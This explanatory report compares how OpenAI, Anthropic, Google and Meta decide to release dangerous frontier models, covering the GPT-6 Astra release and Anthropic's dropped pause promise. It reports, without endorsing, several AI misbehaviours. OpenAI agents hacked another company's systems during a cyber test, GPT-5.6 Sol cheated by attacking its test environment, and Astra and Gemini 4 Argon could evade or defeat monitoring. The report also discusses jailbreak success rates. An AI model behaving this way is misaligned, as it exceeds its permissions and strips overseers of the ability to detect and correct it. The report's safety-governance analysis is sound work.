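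Version 2 also added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to a changing frontier in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

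This is the argument from marginal risk with conditions attached. The public acknowledgement is a constraint, since a company might be embarrassed to announce that it was lowering its standards. The last condition is weaker than it looks, because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer with a comparable model. If that developer has no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with almost any safeguards of its own.

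Competitors can also affect the decision without any announcement. One factor the Safety Advisory Group weighs in every case is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A release might therefore look acceptable partly because of rivals' models, without OpenAI having to invoke the clause.

### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release in 27 days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then began tightening controls on its research, although Astra had no part in the incident. Astra's test results arrived a few weeks later.

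On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had concluded the night before. It said that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and expanding its tests of the safeguards (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were ready, as the framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Three days later, Axios suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

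On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and said that meeting the new standards had caused great cost and delay.

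On **28 August**, OpenAI restarted the large training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It had held back its larger runs for future versions of Astra, so the delay mostly affected later models.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It said in the same post that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

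OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable OpenAI had broadly deployed. OpenAI withheld the most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users. It first gave these functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted people and organisations that defend computer systems.

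The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did in August. The company named a threshold, reported that a model might have reached it, and stopped some valuable work. It is less certain that OpenAI did everything the framework required. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI can reply that those controls were the Critical standard, specified within days, and that work complying with them could properly continue. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework first and did not, so nobody outside the company could compare the controls with a standard written before it had a model to apply them to.

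### What the evidence for release was worth

The evidence that Astra was dangerous is strong, though the designation still took some judgement. The model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Company experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and it succeeded against both without guidance. It took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that lacked some normal protections, and another 12 hours to break the official release.

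However, the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the experts' published trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security laboratory that tested the model for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The system card gives numerical thresholds for the biology tests but none for the cyber tests. OpenAI could probably have defended a rating of High, but it chose the more cautious rating.

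On safeguards, *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, other AI models wrote the prompts and were instructed to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore bound to score poorly. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them. Neither percentage measures how the models treat ordinary requests.

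A refusal rate of 91.5 percent also means that about one prompt in twelve succeeded. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight different prompts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI ran this test with its other protections switched off, so the product should be considerably harder to break. The refusal rate is good evidence that Astra's refusals had improved, but by itself it does little to show that the remaining risk was small.

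Better evidence comes from tests of the whole system. Previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working attacks on the benchmark. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help build attacks, so the company added protections against these and kept testing. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI still writes that any model of this type is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests.

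Withholding the strongest functions greatly limited what most users could do. When asked to create a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks in its ordinary form and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. For users with that access, safety depends mainly on whether OpenAI has chosen them well and can keep impostors out of their accounts.

OpenAI also tested what Astra might do without a malicious user, by giving models very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It had disclosed at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes escape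 detection when testers told it to. If the model tried to hide its abilities during a test, the company wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This somewhat weakens the other evidence, much of which comes from the model's behaviour in tests.

These results do not show how much risk was acceptable. According to the system card, a confidential Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report but not the recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group had doubts or attached conditions. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the framework required safeguards, but OpenAI decided what they had to achieve, which users could have the strongest functions and when the testing had gone on long enough.

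### Would the 2023 rule have allowed it?

OpenAI's old rule probably allowed the release of some models with critical abilities, because it forbade release only if a model's rating was still above medium after OpenAI had applied its safeguards.

Under the 2023 criteria, Astra without safeguards would have rated at least high in cybersecurity, since it could develop valuable attacks on hardened targets unaided, but it might not have rated critical. One criterion for critical then required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which OpenAI later reduced to many hardened critical systems. The other, carrying out novel attacks given only a general goal, has not changed. OpenAI did not say which criterion Astra met, but its plain-language description of the model's abilities resembles the first.

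The ordinary public version would then have needed a post-mitigation score of medium. A model at that level can make a human attacker much more productive, such as by more than halving the time key tasks take, but it cannot produce high-value attacks by itself. A completion rate of 2.4 percent would support that score, as would the failure of known jailbreaks to produce working attacks. The old rule called for testing against the worst known case, so undiscovered jailbreaks would not have counted. The version for users with stronger access is harder to fit under the old rule, because it keeps most of its dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI had written in 2023 that restricting a release to trusted parties could itself be an effective mitigation.

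A separate condition for models that were critical before safeguards would have been harder to meet. OpenAI needed "dependable evidence" that such a model would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. Astra's record in the cheating test counts in its favour, but OpenAI's admissions about monitoring and the limits of its tests make it difficult to call the evidence dependable. If Astra rated only high under the 2023 definitions, the condition would not have applied.

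So the change of rule may not have changed the outcome, but it did change what OpenAI had to assert. The old version would have required OpenAI to rate the safeguarded model medium and justify that rating against a written description, while the new one required it to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient.

### A framework waiting for its next version

OpenAI announced on 18 August, while Astra was still in testing, that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release and to suit more capable models. Press reports put it more strongly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* said OpenAI would rewrite the document, much of which dated from 2023, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered the original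 obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. As recently as May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The company has since described new practices without putting them into a new version. On 29 September it issued guidelines for reinforcement learning, which included an ambition to write safety cases. These are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quoted OpenAI as saying it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

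By 18 November, OpenAI had written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also described three stages in a model's life. Models start in closed research environments, then OpenAI's employees use them for practical work, and finally the company releases them to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of one it held back because it needed more time to meet its standards.

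The review before internal use is a substantial addition. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI's clearest conditions applied to public release, with some further requirements for internal use of the most capable models. Under the staged system, every model should face a barrier before employees start giving it real work. At each barrier, OpenAI applies a familiar test, asking whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

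In the blog post, OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group assesses every release within its scope. The phrase could mean less scrutiny than before, or it could just be loose wording, and only a new framework would settle which. The board's Safety and Security Committee keeps its oversight role.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by early December 2026. It promised in April 2025 to review the framework at least once a year, but a review does not have to lead to a new version. Its published standard for a Critical model is therefore still an instruction to halt development until a standard exists, plus its own accounts of what it did for Astra.

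## How does Anthropic decide, and why did it drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic's rules once had the same gap as OpenAI's. They required the company to stop at a level of danger for which it had not yet defined adequate safeguards. Anthropic had not had to pause for any model by February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause.

### The policy from 2023 to 2025

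In the first version, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both a model and the precautions it needed. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, used capability thresholds to describe what a model could do, and ASLs to describe the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place once a model reached a threshold. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 had one standard for deployment and another for securing the model's weights.

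Version 2.0 also shifted the burden of proof, so that doubt counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than rely on the model failing a fixed set of tests.

Some changes in Anthropic's changelog went the other way. Version 2.0 made a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing but did not automatically require more safeguards. Version 2.1, of March 2025, split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 2.1 also dropped the 2023 promise to define the next safety level in advance, so ASL-4 was still largely undefined when Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025. Shortly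 before that, version 2.2 had narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.

Anthropic kept its commitment to pause through all these changes. In version 2.2, it still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

### Applying the third level to Claude Opus 4

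In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Holden Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model coaching a novice through making a weapon was low, though it had not established that the model could do this. Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy.

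The evidence did not become much clearer afterwards. According to Anthropic (2026), its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

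The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without the policy. Classifiers slow down products and sometimes block innocent customers. Several departments had to cooperate to run them, decide who deserved an exemption and get partner companies to apply the same rules, and a public goal backed by the leadership made this easier.

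The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a very large file of weights. But staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought the safeguards had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. He also worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

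Still, the if-then rule had worked once. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards solely because it was unsure whether the rule's condition had been met. It called the cost reasonable, and it did not have to pause.

### What version 3.0 promises

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced a single list of thresholds and required safeguards with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarises both parts as they stand in version 3.4, of July 2026. SL4 is a security level defined by the research institute RAND and meant to protect model weights from thieves working for a state.

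| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model replaces scarce expert knowledge | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting and responding to threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near SL4 |
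| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: the model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the model will not do so |
| Automated research: the model replaces or dramatically speeds up top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering attackers backed by states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

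Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the risk for which OpenAI rated Astra Critical. So when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, it was not applying a threshold in the policy.

Suppose attackers found a way past the biological classifiers and Anthropic could not fix the flaw. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have lacked a required safeguard and should have stopped offering the model. Under version 3.0, it promises to maintain the protections but does not specify what it will do if it fails. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause then.

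Three new elements are meant to make up for the missing commitment. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable and doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. Anthropic had also launched its planned security research projects by April. It grades its own progress, but outsiders can at least see which goals it has met, changed or missed.

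The second is a risk report every three to six months. It covers all publicly released models and any internal ones that Anthropic thinks could pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the residual risk in absolute terms and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

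Anthropic may also argue from marginal risk, a comparison with rivals that it rejected in 2023. If it relies partly on this argument while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must describe how its rivals compare and what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, must also approve the report.

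Third, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it will not necessarily delay a release.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The promise to pause now covers situations where pausing would do little harm to Anthropic's competitive position, but not the more likely case of a close race in which some developers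 are careless.

### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic has revised the new policy four times. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2, of 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3, of 26 May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. In Anthropic's original wording, a model crossed it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make a weapon far more destructive than Covid-19. The new wording also covers weapons about as destructive as Covid-19, but requires a more capable model, one that can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

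Version 3.4, dated 8 July, appears to be the latest. It requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public risk report. Anthropic must also now give the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Previously, that report went to all staff with regular clearance.

It also redefined the threshold for automated AI research for the second time since February. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding standard. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

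Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep overall progress steady while other sources of progress slow down, even if progress would be dramatically slower without the tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. A company could therefore come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

### Would a lone pause make things worse?

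Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause is that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to act by the time models became that dangerous, but found that policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

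The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause would last, and Karnofsky had a very long one in mind. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross the next thresholds, which people generally took to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to put that protection in place in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, according to figures from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). A company that stopped for two years could expect all these competitors to overtake it.

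The argument is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. No incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delays costly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still considers a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. OpenAI had also suspended some training that summer. These cases suggest that Anthropic could have kept a limited promise, such as a delay of up to three months, though they don't show that a company could survive a pause of years.

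The argument also assumes that Anthropic would remain more careful than the companies it was racing. A LessWrong commenter, under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a developer's caution depends on how it behaves, so a developer that matches a reckless rival's speed is no longer the cautious one. Anthropic can answer that it still maintains safeguards some rivals lack, though that answer becomes weaker as models' capabilities exceed what the ASL-3 safeguards were designed for.

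Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" to show that the strongest safeguards were out of reach. However, Anthropic also moved the old ASL-4 security standard from its own commitments to its industry recommendations, and Williams and Freund equate that standard with SL4, one level down. The impossibility of SL5 doesn't justify that change. Karnofsky's estimate of the time needed is a better reason, but it is one insider's judgement.

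Williams and Freund also disagree with Karnofsky about how the world would react to a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have spurred others to act. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone that they are dangerous, so a pause would look like a false alarm. The unclear evidence about Claude Opus 4 supports his view. But Anthropic did not pause then, so nobody knows how governments would have responded.

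### Do costly thresholds discourage honesty?

Anthropic's second argument is that the pause commitment distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a ruinous slowdown with little visible public benefit. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

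This seems the stronger of the two arguments. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

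OpenAI's cautious rating of Astra fits the same pattern, since its framework let the company decide which safeguards were sufficient. Companies may be more willing to admit that a model is dangerous when they can bear the consequences.

But Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under version 3.4, it must get an outside review only if it both concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and redacts important parts of the risk report, or if the Trust asks for one. So the company still decides whether the strictest checks apply to it, and has some reason to decide that they don't.

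### Was the pause ever unconditional?

The old policy always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A footnote in version 2 contained a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

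Anthropic could also change the policy at any time. Well before the rewrite, the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly.

Many people had nevertheless understood it as a firm promise. One commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and recalled none saying that it depended on what other companies did. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but was surprised by how few specific examples people gave of promises they had relied on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanked the company for admitting the change in advance, but concluded that it had broken promises people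 relied on and made it harder to trust in future.

Karnofsky is right that the pause, as written, was conditional. But Anthropic did not invoke the escape clause in February 2026. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones continued, "has not yet arisen". It removed the promise because it expected the exception to apply later, and the clause did not cover that case. Anthropic's power to amend the policy did allow the removal, but a company with that power can release itself from any promise it makes about its own conduct.

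### Why two critics came round

Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively, because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering the same transparency. They also thought Anthropic was doing too little to promote regulation, given its own argument that no company could solve the problem alone. In their view, it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for the most capable models, while giving up relatively little. They wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses its redactions.

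They came to view the change more favourably after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind, or kept it and later invoked the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they did not think much had been lost. They also valued the reports on internal models, the concrete roadmap and the fact that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. In their view, whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

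Anthropic could instead have kept the promise to pause for ASL-3, which it already meets and promises to maintain, and dropped it only for safeguards it could not achieve alone. The argument about competition is not a reason against this, because a company that expects to keep its protections in place loses little by promising to stop if they lapse.

In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If he is right, Anthropic's reports about its models matter more than the policy's requirements.

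### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published the first report, its *Risk Report* (2026), with version 3.0. It based its argument about sabotage first on what it expected from its experience with earlier models and its training methods, and then on the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic also concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR saw some unpublished material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

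In the 186-page second report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic again justified going ahead mainly by arguing that the risk left after its safeguards was low, but with less confidence than before. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

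Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low. It reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its production systems. AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so the rating had to rest more on judgement. Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment more formally than its arguments about research and weapons, according to another post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

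Anthropic also disclosed that the biological weapons classifiers it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 had not been running on its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million in all, from May 2025 until April 2026. Its earlier argument for going ahead had relied partly on those classifiers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, and it now rated the risk from known types of weapon higher than it had then.

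A company facing an automatic pause would have a strong reason to play down such a discovery. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

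## What do Google, Meta, xAI and other developers require before release?

Meta changed its framework on 7 April 2026, Google on 17 April and xAI on 30 June, all within months of Anthropic's rewrite. All three frameworks allow a release once the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. They differ in what the company measures first and in how much of the standard outsiders can see.

### Google's critical capability levels

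Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the latest listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. It then uses RAND's scale to recommend how securely a developer should guard the weights of a model at that level. A recommendation of "2+" means RAND's level 2 plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

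| Area | A model reaches the critical level if it | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm at severe scale | 2+ |
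| Accelerating AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One level covers weapons, and the other covers a model that understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

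Google tests for all this with early warning evaluations, which it runs before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Testers give the model extra tools and computing time, to approximate the systems other people will build with it. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to flag that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. A later version of the same model gets another full assessment only if it has become more capable in a way that could undermine the case for the earlier version. Google may also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers.

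When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the threshold instead. That is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy. But the framework does not require Google to publish its reasons, and a company under pressure to launch will find moving the threshold easier than adding safeguards.

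### The safety case, and what rivals have to do with it

If a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case before releasing it. Staff develop safeguards, attack them, estimate the remaining risk and argue that it is acceptable. A tracked level requires the same risk assessment but no safety case. Release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the result. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, but the framework's one-paragraph section on governance names no office. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. It still considers version 3.1 an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security.

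For the three misuse areas, Google requires these safeguards only for external releases. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop its own staff from misusing a model. For the levels that concern AI research, the review also covers high-risk internal uses, such as having a model automate research.

Google judges whether a model has reached a misuse level by how much it helps compared with a world without generative AI, so rivals' models do not affect that judgement. But if a competitor already offers an equally able model with weaker safeguards, Google's reviewers may count that in favour of release. OpenAI and Anthropic must disclose some uses of this argument from marginal risk, but Google's framework does not require disclosure.

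Competitors also affect how well Google has to guard its model weights. Google may accept less than the recommended security if it protects its models as well as other developers protect similar ones. For a model that could automate its research teams, Google recommends security level 4, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

### How Google applied the framework to Gemini 4 Argon

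Gemini 3.1 Pro set off Google's cyber alert but did not reach the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google reported a significant step up for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for weapons. Google reached the same finding for the tracked level on evading oversight, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

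On 30 September 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. It also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Google's engineers were already using the model in their daily work, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reported. By the end of October Argon was available in the Gemini app and Google's AI search mode, and Google was also releasing its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, to cyber defenders first, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*.

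The framework's warning came with a staged release and new safeguards, including classifiers, action against abusive accounts, and monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The framework requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level, but Google's phrase "cannot rule out approaching" leaves open whether Argon had reached one.

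The evidence is also hard to judge from outside. Google stated that the results of its expert attacks "satisfied required launch thresholds". This did not reassure Mowshowitz, who often could not tell what the reported scores meant. He also noted that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested, and that it could often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it had reason to, though doing so made it worse at hard tasks. The ability to defeat monitoring matters because Google described chain-of-thought monitoring as one of its most effective techniques. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made reasonable release decisions so far, but he complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

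### Meta starts from the catastrophe

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with the outcomes Meta wants to prevent and works backwards to the model. An outcome qualifies if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to cause today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. One example is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills.

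For each catastrophic outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios. In the scenario closest to a novice building a weapon, a small group becomes able to carry out complex scientific laboratory work. Meta then lists what a model would need to help, such as doctoral-level expertise in the relevant speciality and the ability to explain it to a lay reader, and tests for those abilities. Because the catastrophes stay the same as models change, Meta can replace its tests without redefining the danger.

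Based on the tests, Meta gives a model one of three ratings. A model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could do so. It is also critical if both its release would "uniquely enable" a scenario (the model would be the essential controlling factor) and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of release. All other models are rated "moderate or lower".

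In the first version, from February 2025, "uniquely enable" was the main test for both higher ratings. This favored a company that published its weights, because a model that coached a novice no better than a competitor's downloadable model would not have uniquely enabled anything, however dangerous the two were together. More models should fail the new test, since a model can be a material factor without being the only one.

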